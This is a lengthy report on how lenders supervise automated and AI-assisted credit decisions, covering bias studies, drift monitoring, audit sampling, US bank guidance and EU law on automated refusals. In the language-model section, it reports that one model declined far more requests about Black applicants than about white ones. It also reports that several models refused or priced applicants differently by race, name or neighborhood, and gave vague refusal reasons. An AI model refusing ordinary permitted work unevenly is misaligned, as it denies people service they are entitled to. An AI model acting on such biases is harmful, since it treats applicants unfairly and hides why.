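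Lenders might do better to show underwriters their results for groups of loans. For instance, an underwriter could learn that 3 of the 50 borrowers she approved despite a predicted default risk of 12 percent had defaulted, when the model predicted 6. That difference could be luck, so she would need several hundred such loans before drawing conclusions. Most mortgage defaults also take years to appear. Green and Chen did not test this kind of feedback.

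The lender should also examine a random sample of the decisions where the reviewer agreed with the software. If it investigates only overrides, she can avoid investigation by never overriding. When a loan goes bad, the lender should ask whether she made the required checks, regardless of whether she agreed with the software. This recommendation follows from Züger and colleagues' concern about fear of blame, but they did not test it.

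### Planted errors and workload limits

Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert and measure how many they catch. A lender could do the same with fake applications that contain a forged pay stub or a misread bank statement.

The main advantage of planting errors is that the lender knows where they are. An underwriter who reviews 480 files a month will receive about five with real errors if the AI misreads 1 percent of them. If she misses two, nobody may find out. One planted file a day would add 20 known errors a month, at a cost of $1,200 in reviewing time. If she caught 14, the lender could roughly estimate that she catches 70 percent of errors. That estimate would be too high if the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones, so the lender should copy the planted errors from mistakes its AI has made.

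Lenders could also use planted errors to learn how many files an underwriter can handle. Green and Chen, Dell'Acqua and the Joint Research Centre each gave everyone the same number of cases, so their experiments don't show where to set a limit. A lender could randomly assign some underwriters 24 files a day and others 12, and compare the share of planted errors each group finds. If the first group finds 50 percent and the second finds 80 percent, the lender can decide whether catching the extra errors is worth employing twice as many underwriters. If both find 50 percent, the extra time per file didn't help, and the lender should look at how underwriters use their time.

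## Does human discretion make lending fairer?

In US mortgage lending, human discretion does not seem to have narrowed the racial gap in refusals. According to Bhutta and colleagues, lenders refused 18 percent of Black applicants and 8 percent of white applicants in 2018 and 2019. If lenders had always followed their automated underwriting systems, they would have refused about 14 percent of Black applicants and 5 percent of white applicants, and the gap would still have been about 9 percentage points.

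The gap alone can't tell us whether lenders treated anyone unfairly, because the two groups' finances also differed on average.

### Two kinds of discrimination

Disparate treatment means treating similar applicants differently because of race, sex or another protected trait. Suppose a Black applicant and a white applicant have identical files, with the same missed card payments and the same surgery. An underwriter who accepts the white applicant's letter but asks the Black applicant for more proof is engaging in disparate treatment, whether she dislikes Black people or believes they are riskier on average.

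Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages one group more than others without sufficient justification. For example, a lender that raises its minimum credit score to 680 will probably turn away a larger share of Black applicants than white applicants. In Bhutta's data, Black applicants had an average score of 685, compared with 726 for white applicants. According to *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), US courts have let lenders defend such rules only by showing that they help judge creditworthiness.

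People can treat identical files differently because of race, make decisions that have a disparate impact, or misjudge a whole group's risk. A scoring model with no data on race or close proxies for it can't do the first, but it can do the other two. A language model that reads names, addresses and letters can do all three.

### Nine million mortgage applications

Bhutta and colleagues looked for disparate treatment in nearly 9 million applications that had gone through one of the three main automated systems. They compared minority applicants with white applicants whose applications were increasingly similar to theirs.

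| Extra refusals compared with white applicants, in percentage points | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| By lenders, before any adjustment | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| By lenders, with the same automated recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| By lenders, with the same recommendation and similar recorded risk factors | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| By the automated systems, with similar recorded risk factors | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

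The comparison accounts for risk factors, including credit score, debt-to-income ratio, loan-to-value ratio and income, as well as the lender, county and month. In a study of Boston lenders in the early 1990s, Munnell and co-authors found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants after similarly detailed adjustments. Bhutta and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to better compliance with fair lending law.

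Overlays help explain why the gap for Black applicants falls from 4.3 to 2.0 points. Black applicants have lower scores on average, so more of them meet the system's standard but not the lender's own minimum.

Bhutta and colleagues argue that some of the remaining 2-point gap reflects risk they couldn't observe. The automated systems, which don't use race, also refused Black applicants 1.5 points more often than white applicants with similar recorded figures. They must have responded to something missing from the researchers' data, such as the applicants' savings.

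The researchers then measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was, based on how often it refused white applicants with similar recorded figures. The unexplained gap for Black applicants was 0.7 points among the least strict third of lenders and 3.8 points among the strictest third. We would expect this if strict lenders demanded more savings from everyone and Black applicants had less saved. In a smaller group of lenders, the stricter ones also had fewer early delinquencies among borrowers with similar recorded figures, so their overlays probably screened out some real risk.

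The evidence from strict lenders suggests hidden risk, but unequal treatment could produce the same pattern, because a lender that refuses more people gives its underwriters more chances to treat applicants differently. Hidden risk is also a weaker explanation for Hispanic and Asian applicants, because the automated systems treated them almost exactly like similar white applicants.

Lenders often attributed the unexplained refusals to incomplete applications or to information they couldn't verify. These reasons could be neutral, or they could mean that lenders gave some applicants less help. Survey data show that Black borrowers were far more likely to have to redo paperwork because of processing delays, even after researchers accounted for differences in loans and finances.

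Even if overlays explained the whole gap, they could still be unfair. Bhutta and colleagues point out that these stricter standards may not be entirely justified when the government carries most of the credit risk.

### Who benefits from overrides

Lenders and automated systems disagreed about 15 percent of Black applicants, 10 percent of Hispanic applicants, and 8 percent of white and Asian applicants. Combining these figures with the refusal rates gives a rough estimate of how often lenders overrode the system to approve an applicant and how often they overrode it to refuse one.

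| Out of every 100 applicants | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| System did not approve | 14 | 5 |
| Lender refused despite the system's approval | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| Lender approved without the system's approval | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Lender refused in total | 18 | 8 |

Lenders' overrides of automated denials helped a larger share of Black applicants than of white applicants, mainly because the systems had turned down a larger share of Black applicants. But among applicants the systems had turned down, lenders approved about two fifths of Black applicants and about half of white applicants. When Bhutta and colleagues compared applicants with similar recorded risks, lenders' overrides of both approvals and denials were less favorable to minority applicants.

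The unexplained gap for Black applicants was about 3.9 points at financial technology companies, which automated more of the process, and 2.0 at other lenders. This is some evidence against the idea that prejudiced underwriters cause the gap, although the financial technology companies may have had stricter overlays.

*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, which uses different data, reports more favorable results for automation. Minority borrowers had less access to credit than otherwise identical white borrowers, even when they had the same loan officer. Automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access but slightly larger gaps in cost, though it may not have caused either difference.

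### Why approvals change during the month

Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu (2026), in *Temporal Focal Points and Economic Outcomes*, studied how the unexplained racial gap in mortgage approvals changes over the month. Applications arrive steadily through the month, but about half of loans close in the last week. In the first week, the approval rate for Black applicants was 2.4 percentage points lower than for white applicants with similar recorded risks and the same automated recommendation, and in the last week the gap was about zero.

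The mix of applicants doesn't change during the month, so hidden risk alone wouldn't explain why the gap disappears. Giacoletti and colleagues attribute much of the change to loan officers' incentives. Officers often have monthly targets, and one sample contract requires at least three loans or $600,000 of lending a month. They don't make the final credit decision, but they can help an applicant correct an error or find a missing document. An officer who is still short of a target near the end of the month has more reason to work on a difficult file.

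Two further results support this explanation. The gap narrowed more when an officer had made fewer loans than most of her colleagues the month before. In most tests, loans to Black borrowers that closed in the last week performed relatively better, so officers don't seem to have met their targets by making bad loans.

The main difficulty is that the data give the date when a loan closed, not when the underwriter approved it. Suppose a lender approves 80 Black applicants and refuses 20 in each half of the month. If paperwork delays 10 of the first half's closings and the loan officer hurries to finish them before the month ends, the approval rate will appear to rise from 78 percent in the first half to 82 percent in the second, even though the same people received loans.

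Giacoletti and colleagues considered whether borrowers choose to close late because doing so reduces the interest they owe at closing. They estimate that borrowers' choices explain less than half of the narrowing, and probably about a quarter. But paperwork delays usually aren't the borrower's choice, and their survey evidence shows that Black borrowers were 7 percentage points more likely to have their closing delayed. The fall from 2.4 points to zero may therefore overstate how many more people got loans because officers tried harder.

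The estimates used to differ much more. An earlier version of the paper, *Using High-Frequency Evaluations to Estimate Discrimination*, estimated that loan officers' subjective judgment lowered approval rates for Black applicants by 3.5 to 5 percent, at least half of the observed gap. Bhutta and colleagues objected that it had not adjusted the gap for credit scores, debt-to-income ratios or loan-to-value ratios. The 2026 version includes all three, and its first-week gap of 2.4 points is close to the 2.0 points Bhutta and colleagues found for the whole month.

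The remaining disagreement is about how to interpret those 2 points. The monthly pattern is consistent with two explanations. Officers may postpone every difficult file regardless of applicant, a neutral habit that affects Black applicants more. Or they may chase documents for white applicants but not for Black applicants with equally messy files, which is disparate treatment.

The choice of loan officer may also affect fairness. Frame, Huang and colleagues found in *The Impact of Minority Representation at Mortgage Lenders* that minority borrowers were less likely to complete an application, get approval and take up the loan. These gaps were significantly smaller when the borrowers worked with minority officers, and those borrowers also defaulted less. Leniency alone should have raised defaults. The officers may instead have communicated better with these borrowers or worked harder on their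 files. Either would be a fairer use of discretion than the favoritism that seems to have reduced profits at the Chinese small-business lender.

### When a model knows less about some groups

A model can also disadvantage a group because it has poor information about them. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit records of 50 million Americans to data on their mortgages and backgrounds. A widely used credit score was 7 to 9 percent less accurate, measured by AUC, at predicting default for minority or low-income mortgage applicants. Rejected applicants had no mortgage to default on, so the researchers looked at whether they repaid other debts, such as car loans.

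Suppose a lender breaks even on loans with a 10 percent risk of default. Half of a group's members have a 4 percent risk and the other half a 20 percent risk. An accurate score lets the lender approve the safer half. If the score can't distinguish the two halves, everyone appears to have a 12 percent risk, and the lender refuses them all. If the average risk were 8 percent, the lender would approve everyone. An inaccurate score therefore does the most harm to good borrowers in groups whose average risk is above the lender's cutoff.

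Blattner and Nelson found that better statistical methods, including separate models for different groups, barely reduced the difference in accuracy because some people's credit records had too few accounts or too short a history. They estimate that equally precise scores across groups would reduce the gap in approval rates by about half.

An underwriter could help these applicants by collecting information that the score lacks, such as two years of rent payments from someone with only one credit card. But the underwriter would have to get and verify more documents, and minority applicants already seem to have more trouble at that stage.

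### Errors that favor one group

A model's errors can also favor a minority group. Coots and colleagues examined 79,251 personal loans from 2019 that software had approved and priced without human involvement. If the software had priced risk correctly, loans to different groups should have been about equally profitable. The annual return was 7.7 percent on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3 and 8.8 percent on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It was 8.3 percent on loans to men and 9.1 percent on loans to women.

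The researchers couldn't see the lender's risk scores, so they built a similar model from the same data. It underestimated default risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women, which suggests that women were paying too much. Adding race and sex to the model corrected both errors, but US law forbids lenders to use them. The correction would also have reduced the approval rate for Black applicants by 3 percentage points.

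This lender's errors therefore hurt women and helped Black borrowers, at least among people who got loans. Comparing profits can't show whether the software refused creditworthy people.

### Language models on mortgage files

Language models can respond directly to an applicant's race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 real mortgage applications and changed only the applicant's race and credit score. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. In other experiments, they replaced the stated race with a name or a city.

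| What the model saw | Approval gap against Black applicants | Extra interest for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 8.5 points | 0.35 points |
| A typically Black or white name | 1.3 points | 0.10 points |
| A city with many or few Black residents | Not statistically significant | 0.06 points |
| Stated race, with an instruction to "use no bias" | About zero | 0.14 points |

The gaps were larger for applicants with low credit scores. All eight models tested recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants. One of them, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, answered nearly every request about a white applicant but only 74 percent of those about a Black applicant. A lender using it might have sent Black applicants to a human reviewer much more often than white applicants with the same finances.

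Lenders would not normally tell a model an applicant's race, so the results for names are more realistic. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Instructing the models to avoid bias gave encouraging results, but a later study suggests that lenders shouldn't rely on such an instruction.

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 real applications that lenders had refused. Each model received every application twice, with the applicant's finances unchanged. One version described the actual neighborhood, where many residents belonged to minorities, and the other described a mostly white neighborhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area.

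Three of the four models refused the minority-neighborhood version significantly more often in most comparisons. The largest gap was for mostly Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7 percent of the original applications and 34.0 percent of the altered ones. Telling this model to ignore the neighborhood roughly halved its average gap, from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair lending examiner increased the gap to 14.1 points.

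The fourth model, Mistral-7B, refused both versions almost equally often but gave different reasons. Where it refused both, it gave the reason "Other" for 51.3 percent of the versions set in mostly Hispanic New York neighborhoods, compared with 7.7 percent of the white-neighborhood versions. That reason doesn't tell an applicant what to correct. Another model cited credit history more often in some minority neighborhoods, although the prompt contained no information about credit history.

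These models are much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. The researchers also gave them the neighborhood's minority percentage but no credit score, which may have made them rely on the neighborhood more than they would with a full loan file. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often a real lender's AI would discriminate, but it does support testing the AI's explanations as well as its decisions.

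### What a reviewer can correct

A reviewer reading a single file usually can't detect this kind of bias. If a model refuses 55 out of 100 applicants but would have refused only 34 with a different neighborhood, about 21 of the refusals depend on the neighborhood. The reviewer sees 55 files, each with a plausible reason for refusal, and can't tell which 21 depend on the neighborhood.

Smaller biases are even harder to notice. An underwriter who decides 480 files a month would see about 36 from Black applicants if their share of her files matched that in Bhutta's data. A 2-point gap in refusal rates would mean about one extra refusal every six weeks. A lender would need about 3,200 applications from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 8 and 10 percent. She would need more than seven years to see that many Black applicants, so she can't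 discover her own bias from experience either.

She can still catch some individual errors. If the software cites credit history, she can check the credit report for a problem. But Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether human review would reduce the disparities they found, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment passed on some of an AI's discrimination even after a warning.

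A reviewer who knows the software is biased still has no good way to correct the bias case by case. If she approved extra Black applicants to make up for the software's errors, she would be treating similar people differently because of race. The lender has to fix the model, the data or the rule that causes the disparity.

A lender with a human in the loop therefore needs someone other than the underwriters to compare decisions across groups, including the underwriters' overrides. A person on the loop who watches only individual decisions is no better able than an underwriter to spot differences between groups. That person needs totals for each group and the authority to change or stop the model.

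The effect of applicants' names is easier to test in software than in people. An analyst can run 1,000 applications through a model twice, changing only the names. An underwriter would recognize the second copy, so the lender would have to give the two versions to different underwriters and compare many decisions.

Both kinds of test are easier for mortgages because lenders record applicants' race. US lenders are generally not allowed to collect it for other consumer loans, so they have to estimate it. The lender in Coots's study did this from names and addresses. Mistakes in those estimates can hide part of a real disparity.

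Lenders that refer only uncertain cases to people should also check which applicants they refer. If applicants with thin credit records are referred more often, they will wait longer and depend more on an officer's willingness to chase documents. An officer might get all her clients approved but make the Black ones submit their paperwork twice. Approval rates alone would not reveal this, so the lender should also compare document requests and waiting times across groups.

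## How soon can a person watching the system notice that it is going wrong?

A person on the loop can't stop a fault until she notices it, and how long that takes depends mostly on the kind of fault. If a software update makes every applicant's income read as zero, approvals collapse and she knows within the hour. If the update causes a wrong decision on 1 file in 100, she may need weeks to notice. If borrowers have become more likely to default than earlier borrowers with the same records, she may not find out for a year or more, because they have to miss payments first.

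### The dashboard

The first sign of trouble usually appears on a dashboard that compares the software's recent decisions with its normal pattern. Most changes could have either an innocent or a worrying explanation.

| Measure | Possible fault | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applications approved | A data source has failed | An advertising campaign has attracted different applicants |
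| Average interest rate | The pricing software has an error | The lender's own borrowing costs have risen |
| Share of files referred to people | The software can't read a new type of document | More self-employed people are applying |
| Share of recommendations overridden | Underwriters have noticed a recurring mistake | A new manager prefers caution |

Large faults are easy to notice. If a lender receives 1,000 applications a day and normally approves 60 percent, chance alone will usually keep the daily rate between 57 and 63 percent, so a fall to 45 percent is unmistakable. But a fault that wrongly refuses 1 applicant in 100 lowers the rate by only one point, which is within the normal daily variation.

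With automatic alarms, the analyst doesn't have to watch the dashboard constantly, but sensitive alarms often sound when nothing is wrong. If the dashboard has 20 unrelated measures, and each sets off an alarm by chance on 1 percent of days, she will get a false alarm about once every five working days. After a few months, she may start to dismiss the alarms.

### Reading a sample of files

An auditor who reads complete files can find faults too small to show on the dashboard. Suppose an update makes the AI record one-time housing payments as monthly ones, the mistake that raised the hospital technician's debt ratio. This leads to wrong decisions on 1 percent of the lender's 5,000 weekly files, or 50 a week. The auditor reads 50 randomly chosen files each week.

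Each file has a 99 percent chance of being free of the fault, so the chance that all 50 are free of it is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61 percent. She therefore has about a 39 percent chance of sampling at least one faulty file in any week. She will take about 2.5 weeks on average to find one, and by then about 127 decisions will have gone wrong. There is a 5 percent chance that she will sample no faulty file for six weeks, while 300 applicants get the wrong decision.

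She must also recognize the mistake, which means opening the bank statements. The table shows how much it helps to review larger samples, assuming each review costs $60.

| Files sampled per week | Weekly cost | Chance of sampling a faulty file in a week | Wrong decisions before she notices one, on average, if she recognizes every mistake | The same, if she recognizes 70 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
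| 50 | $3,000 | 39% | 127 | 169 |
| 100 | $6,000 | 63% | 79 | 99 |
| 200 | $12,000 | 87% | 58 | 66 |

Reading 10 files every day instead of 50 at the end of the week is no extra work for the reviewer, and it reduces the average number of wrong decisions from 127 to about 105. She can also catch errors sooner by taking more files from the applicants most likely to be affected. If all the faulty files are among 250 applicants with irregular housing payments, drawing 10 of her 50 files from that group gives her an 89 percent chance of sampling a faulty one in the first week. After an update, she should ask the programmers what they changed and take extra files from the applicants it affects.

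One bad file doesn't prove that anything new has gone wrong. If the AI already makes mistakes on 4 percent of files for various reasons, her weekly sample contains two bad files on average, and the new fault raises that only to 2.5. If she only counted mistakes, she would need about 3,200 files, or more than a year of samples, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. She will notice the fault much sooner if she records the cause of each mistake, since two misread housing payments in a month would stand out.

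### The population stability index

Lenders also watch for drift, a change in applicants, or in how their traits relate to default, that makes a model less accurate. The most common measure is the population stability index. An analyst divides credit scores into bands and compares the share of applicants in each band today with the share when the lender built the model. The index is the sum, over all the bands, of

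(actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the lender expected 20 percent of applicants in the low band, 50 percent in the middle and 30 percent in the high band, but now gets 30, 50 and 20 percent.

| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 | +0.405 | 0.041 |
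| Middle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.081 |

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual rule of thumb, under which a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and one above 0.25 means a substantial change. The index here is about 0.08, so it does not trigger an alarm, even though the low band has grown by half. If default rates are 9 percent in the low band, 5 percent in the middle and 2 percent in the high band, and the lender approves everyone, the overall rate rises from 4.9 to 5.6 percent, or 70 more defaults for every 10,000 loans.

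The index also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. If an advertising campaign brings in safer applicants and the shares become 5, 50 and 45 percent, the index is about 0.27, which counts as a substantial change. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe another harmless shift, in which a new lender checks everybody's credit for a marketing campaign and each check adds an inquiry to a credit report. A model that treats several recent inquiries as a warning sign then rates people as riskier, though nothing about them has changed.

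The fixed thresholds don't account for the number of applicants. With 100 applicants in ten equal bands, chance alone would push the index above 0.1 about a third of the time. With 10,000 applicants, a value of 0.08 is almost certainly a real change. A standard significance test accounts for the number of applicants, but at a large bank it flags trivial changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues show that with 100,000 customers, such a test would reject the hypothesis that the population was stable if the share of men rose from 50 to 50.5 percent.

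One small band can also dominate the total and cause a false alarm, according to *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025). For example, a band that grows from 0.5 to 5 percent of applicants adds 0.104 to the total. An analyst should therefore look at the individual bands as well as the total. Du Pisanie and colleagues recommend a simpler measure, the overlap between the old and new shares. In the table's example, the overlap is 20 + 50 + 20, or 90 percent, so a tenth of applicants have moved to a different part of the range.

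### When the same score means a different risk

Suppose the shares stay at 20, 50 and 30 percent, but a recession doubles the default rate in every band. The index is zero because it uses only scores, which haven't changed. But the overall default rate has risen from 4.9 to 9.8 percent, and the low band's rate is now 18 percent, far above the 10 percent at which the lender breaks even.

More sophisticated monitoring has the same limit. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) introduced different kinds of drift into about 590,000 card transactions and tested whether a combination of warning signals could detect them before anyone knew which transactions were fraudulent. The signals detected every change that affected the transactions' recorded features, but never one that affected only the relationship between those features and fraud. Card fraud differs from loan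 default, but the same reasoning applies to loans, because if applicants look the same as before, their applications can't show that they have become riskier.

Some lenders estimate a model's current accuracy from its own predicted probabilities. Solozobov points out that this estimate is least reliable when it matters most, because it assumes the probabilities are still correct.

### Defaults arrive late

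A lender has to wait for borrowers to repay or default before it can tell whether the probabilities are still correct. Lenders often define default as three missed payments, so even a borrower who never pays anything takes about three months to count as a default. Most borrowers who default pay for a while first. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a lender approves 100 customers with an average default probability of 5 percent over the next 12 months, and can check this prediction only when the year is over. Even then, the lender does not find out which applicants it was wrong to reject.

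A lender can notice a problem sooner by grouping loans by month of origination and comparing the groups at the same age. The table shows the share of borrowers who have fallen two payments behind, as an analyst might see it at the end of October.

| Month the lender made the loans | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| April | 0.2% | 0.7% | |
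| July | 0.5% | | |

Reading down the three-month column, she sees that the July loans are doing much worse. The loans would seem to be getting safer if she looked only at the latest figure for each group, which falls from 1.0 to 0.7 to 0.5 percent. If the lender makes 2,000 loans a month, 10 July borrowers are behind instead of the usual 4, and chance would produce a difference that large less than 1 percent of the time. She has a useful warning after three months, but by then the lender has made another three months of loans.

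Models can also underestimate the risk of young loans. In *Drift or Immaturity?*, Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026) studied 4.2 million mortgages from 1999 to 2019 that Freddie Mac had bought. When they trained models by counting every loan that had not yet defaulted as good, the predicted seven-year default rates for recent loans were typically about 60 percent too low. More data didn't solve the problem. Methods that automatically choose how much past data to use discarded the older loans, because those had more defaults, and kept the youngest, whose outcomes were the least complete.

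One remedy is to estimate what share of defaults has usually appeared by the time loans reach a given age. If a quarter of the defaults in older groups of loans had appeared after two years, a two-year-old group with a 1 percent default rate will probably reach 4 percent. This kind of correction reduced the error by more than half after 2012, but by only 18 to 42 percent between 2006 and 2012, when the housing crisis made past defaults a poor guide to later ones.

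If defaults start to arrive sooner, the standard correction can predict that the final default rate will rise when it will fall. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, a group of borrowers reaches default 30 percent faster than earlier groups, but its final rate will be 10 percent lower. After two years, the correction predicts a final rate 7 percent higher. An early rise in missed payments is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that more borrowers will eventually default.

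Correcting for age also reduced the number of times one automatic drift detector falsely reported a fall in defaults, from 15 to between 2 and 4, but the detector missed more real changes. The lender still has to choose between more false alarms and more missed changes.

### The pandemic

The Covid-19 pandemic disrupted both the borrower data that models used and the repayment records that could have shown the models were wrong. US unemployment rose from under 4 percent in February 2020 to nearly 15 percent in April. In earlier recessions, job losses on that scale had led to many defaults, so a model trained on data from those recessions would have predicted a surge in defaults.

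Instead, Congress sent households money, increased unemployment benefits and let people with federally backed mortgages pause their payments for up to a year. Lenders generally had to keep reporting a borrower as current if she had been current before the pause. So a hotel cook who lost his job in April and paused his mortgage payments could have the same clean credit report in October as a nurse who had worked throughout. Many people also used the government's payments to pay down their credit cards, which improved their credit scores.

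An analyst who relied on the stability index might have seen no change, or a shift toward safer bands. Comparing loans by month of origination was also less useful, because a paused loan didn't show up as a missed payment. A model trained later on 2020 loans could also learn that unemployment hardly matters, which would be true only while the government was replacing people's wages. Yin and colleagues counted outcomes for their more recent mortgages only up to February 2020, so their results don't show whether their correction would have worked during the pandemic.

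Lenders could still react quickly by collecting newer information. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac asked for more recent proof of income and required lenders to confirm that a self-employed borrower's business was still open. A person on the loop could see, without waiting for a year of defaults, that a pay stub from February was weak evidence of a hotel cook's income in May.

### Running a rival model

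A lender can run a second model on the same applications without acting on its answers. If the two models normally agree on 95 percent of files and the figure falls to 88 percent in a week, the analyst knows at once that something has changed. One model's data source may have failed, for example. She can't tell from the disagreement which model is right, but the files they disagree on are good ones to add to the audit sample.

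Two models trained on the same loans tend to make the same mistakes. If both had been trained on mortgages made before 2020, they could have made the same prediction about the hotel cook. A model that used different information, such as recent bank deposits instead of a credit report, would have been more likely to expose the problem.

### Stopping the system

A fault continues until someone with the authority to stop it does so. If the auditor finds the misread housing payments after 127 wrong decisions, but the committee that controls the model takes another four weeks to approve a correction, the total rises to 327. In that case, speeding up the committee's approval could prevent more harm than auditing a larger sample.

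Switching off the software entirely is rarely practical. Seven reviewers can read about 168 files in an eight-hour day, so at a lender that receives 1,000 applications a day, more than 800 would go unread each day. The lender could send reviewers only the 250 files a week with irregular housing payments, which would occupy about two of them full time, or return to the previous version of the software while programmers find the fault. The analyst should be able to order either step without waiting for the committee, since both are easy to reverse if the alarm proves false.

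The lender must then find the applicants who already got a wrong decision and reopen any wrongful refusals.

### What US bank supervisors say

In April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the change in Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

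The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* advises banks to check whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers or market conditions change, and to compare its predictions with actual outcomes. If the two differ meaningfully, the bank should consider adjusting or rebuilding the model. The same applies to vendor models. The guidance sets no alarm level or timetable, and how often a bank should monitor depends on the model, its importance and the data available.

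The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for not following it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The guidance covers conventional scoring models but excludes AI agents and generative AI, which produces text or other content. It therefore does not cover a language model that misreads housing payments on a bank statement. For excluded tools, the regulators say only that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls. They promised to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI.

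The OCC (2026) partly filled this gap on November 4 with a framework for its examiners, which applies mainly to generative AI and agents. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a human on the loop needs the "authority and practical ability to intervene". By that standard, an analyst who can see a fault but must wait four weeks for a committee is hardly on the loop. The framework also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, and testing in advance how the bank would suspend a system and carry on without it.

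These suggestions also create no new requirements for banks. But Tolomia (2026) reports in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* that examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve were already asking banks about "kill switches" for AI during routine examinations. Neither document covers nonbank lenders, which now make most US mortgages, although Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have their own AI rules for lenders that sell them loans.

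## What does the law require a person to do?

Very few laws require a person to decide a loan application. Most let software decide and give the applicant rights afterward, such as the right to a reason for a refusal or to a review by an employee. The laws differ in what triggers them, what the person involved must be able to do, and whether that person must act before or after the decision takes effect.

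### Refusals without a person

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

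This rule has broad exceptions. A lender may let software decide if that is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if a law authorizes it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision. An online lender can argue that the contract exception applies because it couldn't offer thousands of small loans a day without automation. If the argument succeeds, software can refuse the hospital technician at midnight, and a person has to look at her file only if she asks.

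Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines from 2018, European data protection authorities warned that companies can't avoid it by adding a token human. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A clerk who approves every recommendation within seconds probably fails that test, but an underwriter who reads the file passes it, even if she relies on an AI's mistaken summary of the bank statements. Article 22 therefore doesn't help the technician if an underwriter rejects her application because of a misread housing payment.

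### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, gave a bank a woman's credit score, and the bank then refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the company told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in December 2023, ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the result. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The Court of Justice was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask for an explanation from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA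 had produced the score.

An employee's signature on the refusal is therefore not enough to take the score outside Article 22. If a bank refuses 98 of 100 applicants with low scores, the case looks like SCHUFA's, but if its analysts investigate and approve 40, the score is only one consideration among several. The Court set no percentage. The ruling depends on the score's influence, not its accuracy, so the bank that refuses 98 could fall under Article 22 even if its analysts are careful and its score is very accurate.

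The ruling's meaning is less clear for a bank that builds its own model and passes the score to its own underwriter. The bank can explain both the score and the refusal, so the gap that worried the Court doesn't arise.

### What the applicant can find out

In February 2025 the same court ruled on what a company must explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to know, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. Showing her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which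 weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

If the lender explained to the technician that software had refused her at a debt-to-income ratio of 43 percent and would have approved her at 38, she could add up her debts and find the mistake. But the ruling interprets a GDPR right that applies to automated decisions. If an underwriter had refused her based on the same wrong figure, she might get a worse explanation because a person was involved.

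### The new right for consumer loans

For consumer credit, the EU has largely removed that anomaly. Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the new Consumer Credit Directive, covers any assessment of creditworthiness that "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". The consumer organization BEUC describes this as an extension of the GDPR's scope. It would cover cases where an analyst makes the final decision after seeing a computed score, including the "yellow" files at German banks.

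The applicant has a right to human intervention, which means she can get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. It also means she can give the lender her point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects her application must tell her without delay and inform her of the automated processing, her right to a human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision.

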